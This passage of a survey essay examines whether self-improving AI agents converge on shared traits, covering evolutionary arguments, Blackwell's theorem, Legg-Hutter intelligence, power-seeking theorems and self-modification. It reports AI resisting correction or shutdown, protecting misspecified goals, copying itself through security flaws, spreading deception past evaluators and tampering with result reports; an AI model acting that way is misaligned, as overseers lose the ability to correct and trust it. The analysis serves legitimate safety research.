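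He then asks which kinds would spread. Suppose one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The rival's agent has all the first one's options and some extra ones, so it should do better on average. Likewise, people will hesitate to switch off an AI they have built into their daily operations, so it is more likely to survive than one they can easily replace. Hendrycks doesn't regard any of this as progress. He criticises several people who seem to, among them Schmidhuber, the inventor of the Gödel machine, who has written of a grand scheme "leading the universe from lower complexity towards higher complexity".

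Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support the conclusion, since breeding dogs for obedience meets all three. They think Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that selection will act on AI, then draws conclusions that require blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but argue that the difference determines which traits spread.

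The Price equation supports them on this point. It gives the effect of selection on selfishness as a covariance, but does not determine whether that covariance is positive or negative. Hendrycks therefore needs evidence that selfish systems will be copied more than others.

His evidence is partly historical. He argues that competition has already made AI less safe, because developers moved from programs with readable rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks whose abilities surprise their makers. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators insisted on safety. The airline Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, since it has far more uses and engineers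 don't understand its inner workings. But farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and although some potatoes turned out poisonous, the selection was not blind in the way that produces selfishness.

A weakness of the comparison with aviation is that a plane crash is hard to hide, whereas customers of a flattering AI may never find out that it served them badly. Harris's result on deception concerns this situation. Boudry and Friederich wrote that Darwinian deception would need selfishness to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect this. Harris's later model produces such a build-up because its evaluators never change their criteria, which rules out the response that Boudry and Friederich's argument relies on. The disagreement is therefore about whether the people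 who allocate computing power would notice deception faster than it spreads.

Another technical objection is that AI systems don't have a simple family tree, because developers copy ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign systems from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens selection. The objection also counts against Harris's tree, but it is weaker as an argument that selfish traits won't spread, since a trait that wins customers could spread faster if rival companies can copy it.

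Boudry and Friederich, like Hendrycks, expect selfishness if AIs escape human control and copy themselves while competing for computing power. Boudry notes in Quillette that after centuries of effort humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, which shows how hard it is to get rid of something that evolves to survive. The two sides disagree about how close this case is. Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They claim that this behaviour could let uncontrolled evolution begin, not that evolution produced it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry and Friederich also think that humans must always keep control of it.

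### Speed and direction

Boudry and Friederich expect natural selection to matter less as intelligent designers take over, whether those designers are humans or AIs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model what such a change would do. In their model the environment is in one of two states each generation, and only individuals that chose the matching action reproduce. A lineage whose members all chose the likelier action would die out the first time the other state came up. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run instead matches the odds. If one state has a probability of 60 per cent, 60 per cent of the lineage should bet on it. When the probability is $p$ and a share $f$ bets on it, the growth lost per generation is

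$$R_p(f) = p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

The probability then jumps from 40 to 60 per cent, when only one individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt. Under *Darwinian* evolution, nobody's behaviour changes, so the rare type has to take over. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, everyone else learns, closing a tenth of the remaining gap to the best behaviour each generation, and passes the improvement on. Under *agent-directed* evolution, they also draft variants of themselves before learning. Each draft closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it, and they keep the best one. Simulations gave these average numbers of generations.

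| Way of adapting | To cut the loss to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one draft | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten drafts | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the right behaviour starts out so rare. If nobody had it, the population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation. Learning avoids this delay, but in the long run it is faster than selection only if it closes more than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation. Each extra draft helps, but less than the one before. An agent that cares only about speed should make as many drafts as it can, while one that must give up resources for each draft should stop sooner.

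These figures depend on the assumption that every draft is a step in the right direction. Lo and Zhao drop this assumption in a final version of the model, where the evaluator that picks the best draft has the wrong target. The agents then approach the wrong target exactly as fast as they would the right one, and more drafts only get them there sooner. Suppose the evaluator rewards betting 30 per cent on a state whose probability is 60 per cent. The agents improve steadily by the evaluator's measure, while the growth they actually lose per generation rises from 0.08 to 0.19.

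The population as a whole recovers in this model, because the lineage that had the right behaviour from the start eventually outgrows the others. But recovery is slow when the error is small. If the evaluator rewards 50 per cent instead of 60, the population's loss eventually halves only about every 17 generations, whereas agents drafting one variant halve their distance from the evaluator's target in less than two. Recovery also requires that at least one lineage has kept the right behaviour and that reproduction depends on real results, so a company that renewed its agents according to the same faulty evaluator would not get this correction.

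Foresight therefore addresses only part of Hendrycks's worry. An AI that plans its own redesign may avoid the blind selection that makes animals selfish, but it will develop whatever traits its standard of evaluation favors, and faster than natural selection would have produced them.

In all of these models, the direction of change comes from whatever sets fitness, which may be a climate, a set of rivals, a test or a company's budget. Two companies that rewarded different things could produce very different descendants from the same first program. If instead every company rewarded the same thing, agents with different final goals would probably become alike in whatever earned the reward. An observer could then predict a good deal about them without knowing their goals, but would need to know what the companies rewarded.

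## Whether capability can be ranked without a goal

Mathematicians have looked for ways to rank changes without reference to anyone's goals. They have found one for information, which is probably the clearest case of goal-neutral improvement.

### More information

Someone flips a penny and a dime behind a screen. One agent earns money by guessing the penny correctly and another by guessing the dime. A penny sensor shows how the penny landed, and a dime sensor does the same for the dime. The table gives each agent's chance of guessing right.

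| Sensors | Penny agent | Dime agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penny sensor | 1 | 0.5 |
| Dime sensor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Swapping the penny sensor for a dime sensor takes the penny agent's success from 1 to 0.5 and the dime agent's from 0.5 to 1. Whether the swap is an improvement depends on which agent makes it. Adding a dime sensor while keeping the penny sensor harms neither agent, provided the agent gives up nothing else to add it.

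The American statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s which changes resemble the free addition. Suppose that when the true state of the world is $z$, source A gives signal $a$ with probability $A(a \mid z)$, and source B gives signal $b$ with probability $B(b \mid z)$. Source A is at least as informative as B if there are fixed probabilities $G(b \mid a)$, the same in every state, such that

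$$B(b \mid z) = \sum_a G(b \mid a)\, A(a \mid z)$$

An information source A is at least as informative as another source B if someone who sees only A's signals could imitate B by scrambling them at random. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, can expect to do at least as well with A as with B. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the result as a single objective criterion for when more information is unambiguously better.

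Half of the theorem is easy, because an agent with A can always do the scrambling itself and then act as it would have acted on B. The surprising half is that if no scrambling turns A into B, some possible agent would do better with B. (Blackwell did not do all of this alone. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) notes that he credited the definition to unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and part of the proof to Sherman and Stein.)

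The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives two rules that any ranking of information should obey: seeing two things is more informative than seeing one of them, and noise makes a signal less informative. Ranking sensors by what they can imitate fits both rules. An agent with a penny sensor and a dime sensor can imitate one with only the penny sensor by ignoring the dime. An agent with a perfect penny sensor can imitate one whose sensor is right 80 per cent of the time by reversing a fifth of the readings at random. But scrambling the penny's readings reveals nothing about the dime, so a perfect penny sensor cannot be ranked against a dime sensor that is right only 51 per cent of the time.

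Blackwell's ranking is a partial order, so it leaves some pairs unranked. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) loosens the condition by letting $G$ contain numbers that aren't probabilities. This ranks more pairs, but it still doesn't rank the penny sensor against the dime sensor.

Unlike the yeast, a lineage that made only Blackwell improvements couldn't end up worse than its ancestor, because if A can imitate B and B can imitate C, then A can imitate C. These improvements also stay useful if the goal drifts. After the copying error that added staples to the paperclip agent's goal, an extra sensor would still help it make paperclips. If an engineer later restored the original goal, the agent would have lost none of its ability to pursue it.

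### When information does harm

The mathematician I. J. Good published a related theorem in 1966, showing that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility. As Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, this is because the agent can ignore whatever it learns, so every strategy it had before is still available. Information can do harm when part of this reasoning fails.

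The simplest failure is when an added capability uses resources the agent needs. If the dime sensor drains the penny agent's battery, the agent is better off without the sensor. A larger battery might solve the problem, but it uses resources too.

Another problem is that rivals may see what an agent knows. Suppose a casino offers a bet on the penny that pays 1.20 for a right guess and takes 1 for a wrong one. An agent without a sensor can expect to gain 0.10. If the casino notices that the agent has a penny sensor, it withdraws the offer and the agent gains nothing. The sensor would have been valuable if the agent could have hidden it.

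Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a case in which an agent that wants only paperclips would give some up to stay ignorant. A perfect predictor has studied the agent's program and, if it predicted that the agent would later hand back one paperclip, has already given the agent 100. The agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. If it learns the prediction, it will see no reason to hand one back, and the predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent ends up with nothing. If it stays ignorant and treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, it hands one back and finishes with 9. An agent that could commit to handing one back would not need to stay ignorant and would finish with 99.

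An agent can also have goals about its own knowledge. Gallow points out that an agent may prefer not to know what the future holds, like a reader who doesn't want to hear how a detective novel ends. Blackwell's theorem covers every goal that concerns only the state of the world and the agent's action, so it doesn't cover goals about what the agent has seen.

Finally, the agent has to use the information well. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can hurt an agent whose decision rule doesn't pick the best action for every set of beliefs. For example, suppose a bet wins 1 if a guess is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only when confidence is above 75 per cent. A program that bets whenever its confidence exceeds 60 per cent won't bet if it has no sensor. With a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, it will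 bet and lose 0.20 on average. The same sensor would do no harm if the program's threshold had first been raised to 75 per cent, so whether a rewrite is an improvement can depend on which rewrites came before it.

### Averaging over every problem

Few changes help every agent in every situation, and ranking changes by their average benefit isn't straightforward either, as David Wolpert and William Macready showed in the 1990s. Their no-free-lunch theorems for search show that if we give equal weight to every possible problem, all search methods that never check the same option twice do equally well on average. Wolpert proved similar results for programs that learn from examples and are tested on cases they haven't seen.

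Suppose, for example, that a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the third. Whatever the first two digits are, one of the eight possible strings continues with 0 and one with 1, so every rule gets exactly four of the eight right. Repeating the second digit does no better than guessing its opposite, and a more sophisticated rule would do no better than either.

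The usual reply is that problems in the real world aren't all equally likely. People and programs often have to predict things that have patterns, even though nearly all long strings of digits have none. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have probability 1/4, and the other six strings 1/12 each. Guessing that the last digit will repeat is now right two-thirds of the time, and guessing the opposite digit only one-third.

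This reply seems correct, and it supports the case for a shared direction. The theorems vary the problem, whereas the paperclip agent and the proof agent live in the same world and could both benefit from learning its regularities. But the reply only explains how some methods can be better than others. The better methods may still differ from goal to goal, since knowing the patterns in steel prices is little help in finding lemmas.

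### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter replaced the uniform average with one that favours simple environments. They had surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports. Their formula is

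$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of an agent $\pi$, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of what the agent has done and seen. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward is limited. Each environment $\mu$ includes its own rewards, so the sum over $E$ covers different goals as well as different surroundings. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Each environment has a weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program and about one in a billion for a 30-bit program.

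Unlike a partial order, this measure gives every agent a single number. Nobody can calculate the number exactly, and the 2011 paper describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. The weights also fall very steeply as environments become more complex. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

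A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", a basic computer that can run any program. Because switching machines changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, they simply picked one in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier statement of the idea. But length is in the exponent of the formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight about a millionfold.

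Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can greatly change agents' scores. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed, gets the highest possible score when it uses the same reference machine as the test. But another reference machine gives 99 per cent of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. When the test uses that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while other agents can score 0.99 or more. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

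Pareto optimality is a weaker standard that avoids the choice of weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter wrote in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that any agent aiming to be optimal should meet this standard. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent meets it over all computable environments.

Suppose agent B does at least as well as agent A in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two must act differently after some shared history. There is an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the next action is A's choice and 0 at every later step if it isn't. B does worse than A in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

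The set of all computable environments therefore contains one that penalises any given change in behaviour, much as the casino penalised the agent for having a sensor. So no change would count as a goal-neutral improvement if it had to be an improvement in every computable environment. Blackwell's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes a world that doesn't react to what the agent knows.

That test is too strict for agents in our world, where most of these adversarial environments don't exist. Leike and Hutter call their bad machines unnatural, but nobody has managed to define a natural one. One proposal allows only machines that can imitate a standard machine using a short program, though Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. They do find one meaningful criterion that doesn't depend on the machine. It requires an agent's average performance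 to approach the best it can still achieve. But an agent can meet this criterion by entering a trap after which even the best achievable performance is very poor.

So the formula can't supply a neutral scale by itself. An observer could still choose weights that suit the actual world, and different reasonable choices might rank real systems similarly, especially if scores on many tests share one common factor. This agreement would depend on the particular systems and tests, and no theorem of this kind could guarantee it.

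### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis requires only that some situations are useful for most goals, which is a weaker claim than that agents can be ranked. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of the weaker claim for options in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room and stay at the desk or the window. The three final states have rewards of 5, 2 and 1, in some order. A patient agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so it goes wherever the reward is 5. Of the six ways to assign the rewards, switching off is best in two and entering the room is best in four.

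The general argument works by symmetry. If switching off is best under some assignment, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for being at the desk makes entering the room best. Each assignment that favours switching off has a different partner that favours the room, so the assignments that favour the room must be at least as numerous. In this example, the window adds more assignments that favour the room. With a thousand places to stay instead of two, switching off would be best in only one case in 1,001.

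Turner and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the rewards are, as long as the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. "Most" goals means at least half of the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Their proofs assume finitely many states, rewards that depend on states, and an agent that can always see which state it is in and behaves optimally. The version for impatient agents also requires the timing of the options to match, which is a harder condition to satisfy.

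They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to get reward from there on:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

$V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for already being in $s$, and averages over possible reward functions. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values each step relative to the one before it. The fraction puts the result on a common scale. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2 and being at the desk has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random numbers.

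In an appendix, Turner and colleagues adapt the definition to agents that don't know how to reach every state, so that it measures capability as well as circumstances. In a world with five final states and random rewards of the same kind, a patient agent's power is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it can reach the best of three states, and 5/6 if it can reach the best of all five. Learning the last two routes can't make any goal harder to achieve if the agent keeps the other three, just as adding a dime sensor can't hurt the penny agent.

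More power is not always the best choice, even in this model. In one of the paper's examples, a route with a power of 3/4 leads to three final states, and a route with a power of 2/3 leads more directly to two of them. The more powerful route is best for only a third of goals, because the other route is more direct for the rest.

### Objections to counting goals

Gallow considers an agent whose desires we know nothing about. He assumes that we have the same expectation of how much the agent likes each way the world could be, and that learning how much it likes one wouldn't change our expectations about the others. In a single choice between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one action gains it resources, because the agent might care about how it spends its time as well as about the results.

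Gallow finds that an agent with random desires tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, to keep its existing desires, and to choose paths that offer more choices later. This last bias doesn't amount to a wish to survive. Suppose the agent can either play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game, and faces the same choice again each time it plays and survives. Gallow calculates that an agent that plans ahead and sticks to its plan will probably play, because most possible plans begin with playing.

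Gallow finds no bias toward cognitive enhancement. He thinks that, if anything, enhancement leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter. This argument is weak, because we can be unsure what an agent will choose without being unsure whether it will succeed. Few of us could predict a chess champion's moves against a beginner, but we could predict who will win. Tarsney treats some cognitive improvements as ways of extracting more information from the same evidence. An agent that could use them without giving anything up would then gain information and lose nothing. The disagreement is partly about whether real enhancements require agents to give up little enough for this reasoning to apply.

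In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that counting reassigned rewards can predict behaviour. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland for five-sixths of the assignments. The theorem that seemed to predict that agents would avoid shutdown now predicts that they will enter Dreamland.

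If a sensible agent would see the ten dreams as nearly the same and value them alike, the number of states no longer determines what most agents do. Reference machines raise a similar problem, since there too the result depends on how someone chose to describe the world.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, and that the alternatives may never have been likely. Someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to lack all the rearranged values that would favour robbing her. Training likewise makes some goals far more probable than others. Turner and colleagues accept much of this. They note that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and state that their own results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal to learned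 behaviour, but this addresses a different limitation.

Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what it will pursue and what it is willing to do to get it. Money would help him achieve most of his goals, for example, but he won't rob a bank to get it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* challenges an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. It argues that the existing accounts don't support the conclusions about danger that people draw.

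### Tarsney's partial ranking of power

Tarsney's paper replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney compares options by the prospects they leave open, where a prospect assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. He proves that if option X keeps open every prospect that option Y does, plus at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose X than Y. If X also lets the agent shift the probabilities a little in any direction from every prospect that Y offers, the agent is practically certain to choose X, and would accept some small risk or loss to get it.

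Dreamland doesn't undermine this comparison, because no dream is a place in the room, however many dreams there are. Neither option contains the other, so the ranking doesn't compare them. Tarsney assumes that agents care only about final outcomes. He suggests that if an agent might also like or dislike seeking power for its own sake, and we know nothing about which, the two possibilities should roughly balance.

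He concedes that real choices rarely meet such demanding conditions, because most involve giving something up. He also proves that no ranking of all situations can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of an outcome of its choice to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table gives the agent's chance of being satisfied.

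| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We can't tell which kind of power an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best outcome.

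Tarsney's ranking is most informative at the top. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well placed as in any other situation, whatever it wanted. If future agents have a real chance of gaining nearly that much power, their goals may matter little to whether they find it tempting. If they instead have many rivals of similar strength, they would mostly face choices like the one between the proof library and the factory plans, which the ranking doesn't settle.

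## Theory of agents that modify themselves

An agent that could make itself more capable might decline to do so, or might lose its goal in the process. Much of the theory on this question builds on the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he wrote that sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies, including improving themselves and protecting their goals, unless their designers took care to prevent them. He argued that these tendencies could lead even systems with harmless goals to behave harmfully.

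### Reasons to improve

In a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro uses the example of a chess-playing robot. If it finds a way to search positions faster, it will play better in every later game, so the change is worth a lot of effort. A change that slightly altered its goal would do harm for just as long. He therefore expects such a system to put effort into improving itself, but to do so carefully. It would study its own workings, write out its goals explicitly, and protect that record from changes. He doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it, since the robot could build a second program to run the improved code.

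Omohundro also makes the bolder claim that almost all sufficiently powerful systems would converge on the same architecture. Each would become what economists call a rational agent, one that acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function. He expects this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up where it started. Competition removes only the weaknesses that a rival is already exploiting, but a self-improving system could look for all its weaknesses in advance. If Omohundro is right, greater consistency is a direction of improvement that agents share regardless of their goals.

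Bostrom agrees that better reasoning usually helps an agent achieve its goals, but he doesn't think every inconsistency is worth fixing. An agent that never bets, or never meets a clever bookmaker, loses little by having incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Omohundro also expects agents to remove irrationalities only when doing so doesn't take too many resources. Bostrom's other exceptions, such as the agent with reliable advisers and the sea squirt, also depend on whether the benefits of intelligence justify the resources it uses. By contrast, he expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly if it has nearly unlimited ambitions and a chance to become the first superintelligence, because success could let it shape the whole future. Many agents may therefore have a reason to become more intelligent, but how far they go depends on their goals and circumstances.

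### Reasons to change a goal

Bostrom calls the protection of one's final goals "goal-content integrity". An agent that wants paperclips will probably make more of them next year if it still wants them then, so it has a reason now to keep wanting them. He thinks that for software agents, which can easily copy themselves, this motive is in a sense more basic than survival. The agent could accept deletion if another program kept pursuing its goal.

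The simplest exception involves storage. Suppose the agent's utility function includes a long clause about paperclips on Mars. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the clause will matter, and it would then be worth 2,000 paperclips, so it is worth two paperclips a year on average. If the memory it occupies could help make ten a year, the agent should delete the clause.

Other agents can also give an agent reason to change its final goals. A trading partner may refuse a deal unless it can verify that the paperclip agent values keeping promises for its own sake, so the agent might adopt that as a new final goal. Omohundro describes an agent that deters attackers by coming to value revenge and letting them see that it does. An agent can also change its goals to please or frustrate others who like or dislike them. Finally, an agent may have goals about its own goals, like a person who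 wants to become more compassionate.

In each of these cases the agent changes its goal deliberately because the change serves its current goal, so this is not value drift as defined here. But the new goal can outlast the reason for it. An agent that adopted revenge as a goal to protect its paperclips would still want revenge after the threat had gone, even if revenge then left it with fewer paperclips.

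### Reasons to refuse improvement

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws a different conclusion from much the same premises in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). The usual argument that advanced AI threatens humans assumes orthogonality, instrumental convergence, and the difficulty of making a capable system pursue the goal its maker intended. Salib points out that all three assumptions still apply when the maker is an AI. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, which soon starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on.

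The paperclip AI could try to avoid this by giving its successor the same goal. But if that goal is to make as many paperclips as possible *itself*, the successor will try to maximize its own output, and the two will compete for steel. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do.

The successor might also learn a different goal from the same training. Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped. When researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, a paperclip AI that earned its rewards by bending wire might come to value bending itself. If its successor found that casting paperclips earned more reward,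 it might come to value casting. The designers would consider the successor an improvement, but the original AI would consider it a failure. The original AI also couldn't easily copy its real goal into the successor, because that goal would be spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to pass on their goals reliably. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". Humans understand similar dangers and continue anyway, partly because they fear that competitors will. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better by showing one another their code. He concedes that they would need to understand the relevant parts of that code, which is much the same problem that makes goals hard to pass on.

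In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) had reached a related conclusion with a formal model of a "jungle economy", in which any agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI that needed few enough resources to increase its own power would take everything. But Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in power. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can obtain 100 tonnes of steel by trade. A power-seeking AI could seize 10,000 tonnes, but it would spend them on gaining more power and take the original 100 as well. The paperclip AI therefore makes more paperclips if it never switches on the power-seeking AI. It will still switch on a research AI, which can't take anything by force.

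One objection is that the paperclip AI could program the power-seeking AI to hand over what it seizes. Gans replies that the power-seeking AI could never be certain it had enough power to complete its task, so it might keep accumulating it. He accepts that his result fails if a single AI can improve itself while binding its later versions to its original goal. Salib considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable and tries to do without them.

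Omohundro's prediction holds only if an agent can change its abilities without disturbing its goal and knows that it can. Salib's requires that agents usually can't do this and that they recognize it. Each could be right about different changes. Retraining billions of weights might well alter a goal, while faster arithmetic seems unlikely to, and Salib describes better hardware as a relatively low-risk improvement. A cautious agent might therefore make only the changes that are easiest to check, in which case agents would have fewer improvements in common.

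Salib's argument is also a problem for the strong orthogonality thesis, which implies that no tractable goal is especially hard to pass on. The goal "as many paperclips as possible" seems easier to pass on to a separate successor than "as many paperclips as possible made by me". An agent with the second goal could still edit its own code if it counted the edited program as itself.

### Judging the future by present goals

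The Gödel machine's design addresses Salib's worry, since the machine makes only those rewrites that it has proved will serve its original utility function. But *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a machine must miss infinitely many real improvements. To prove that a new program is better, the machine may have to prove that its current program will never solve some problem. Running a program until it solves a problem is enough to show that it does, but no proof system can identify every program that would run forever.

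Most agents will not have proofs, so it matters how they evaluate changes to themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves in any way at any time. Its example is a chess-playing program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The program can replace its utility function with one that always gives the highest score by typing a command instead of a move.

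Suppose the program has ten games left. It will win six of them if it keeps its goal, but if it changes its goal, it will stop trying and win none. Each kind of agent values the two options differently.

| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 6 | 6 |
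| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing how it will play | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its goal or damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version it actually becomes will also choose optimally by the original utility function. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but it never makes a rewrite that leaves it worse off by that standard.

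The proof works whether the agent's goal concerns paperclips or chess, which supports the strong orthogonality thesis. But the proof's assumptions rule out all of Bostrom's exceptions. The utility function can't refer to the agent's own modifications, so the agent has no goals about its goals. The agent's surroundings can't react to those modifications, so it gains nothing by impressing or pleasing others. The proof also assumes that storage takes no resources. The theorem is therefore best read as describing what an agent does when it has no special reason to change its goal.

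The result is also less reassuring for designers than it may sound, because a realistic agent protects whatever goal it has, including one they specified wrongly, and will resist correction. If the designers intended the agent to learn its goal gradually from people, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also does not prevent the chess program from tampering with whatever reports the results of its games.

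### Trusting a successor

Even a realistic agent has to predict what its successor will do, which is hard if the successor is cleverer than the agent. The paperclip agent can't check all of its successor's decisions in advance, because an agent that could do so wouldn't need a successor. It might instead check the successor's method. Suppose the successor takes an action only after proving that it is good for paperclips. If the agent trusts proofs of that kind, it seems it should trust the successor.

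A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and let $\Box P$ mean that $T$ can prove the statement $P$. Löb's theorem says that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ can prove $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it can already prove $P$. If it could prove this for every $P$, it could prove that 0 equals 1.

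Suppose the agent and its successor both reason in $T$. To approve the successor, the agent wants to prove that whenever the successor proves an action to be good, the action really is good. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions it could have proved good itself. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each generation would lose reasoning power.

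Moser and colleagues relate their results to this problem, which is called the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote about it in 2013, and researchers have since looked for ways an agent can trust its successors without becoming inconsistent or too cautious to change. The obstacle doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it is no harder for the paperclip agent than for the proof agent. It applies only to agents that insist on proof. People trust calculators and colleagues on much weaker evidence, and an AI could do the same if it accepted some risk of error.

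### How small errors can grow

The risk matters because Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that never makes a suboptimal choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when an agent's choices can fall slightly short of the best, by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. The agent can get between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step, and it values each step $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Apart from a constant factor, the most that self-modification can have cost it by step $t$, in expected value from then on, is

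$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most any agent could get, so a loss that large leaves the agent with nothing. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives these losses.

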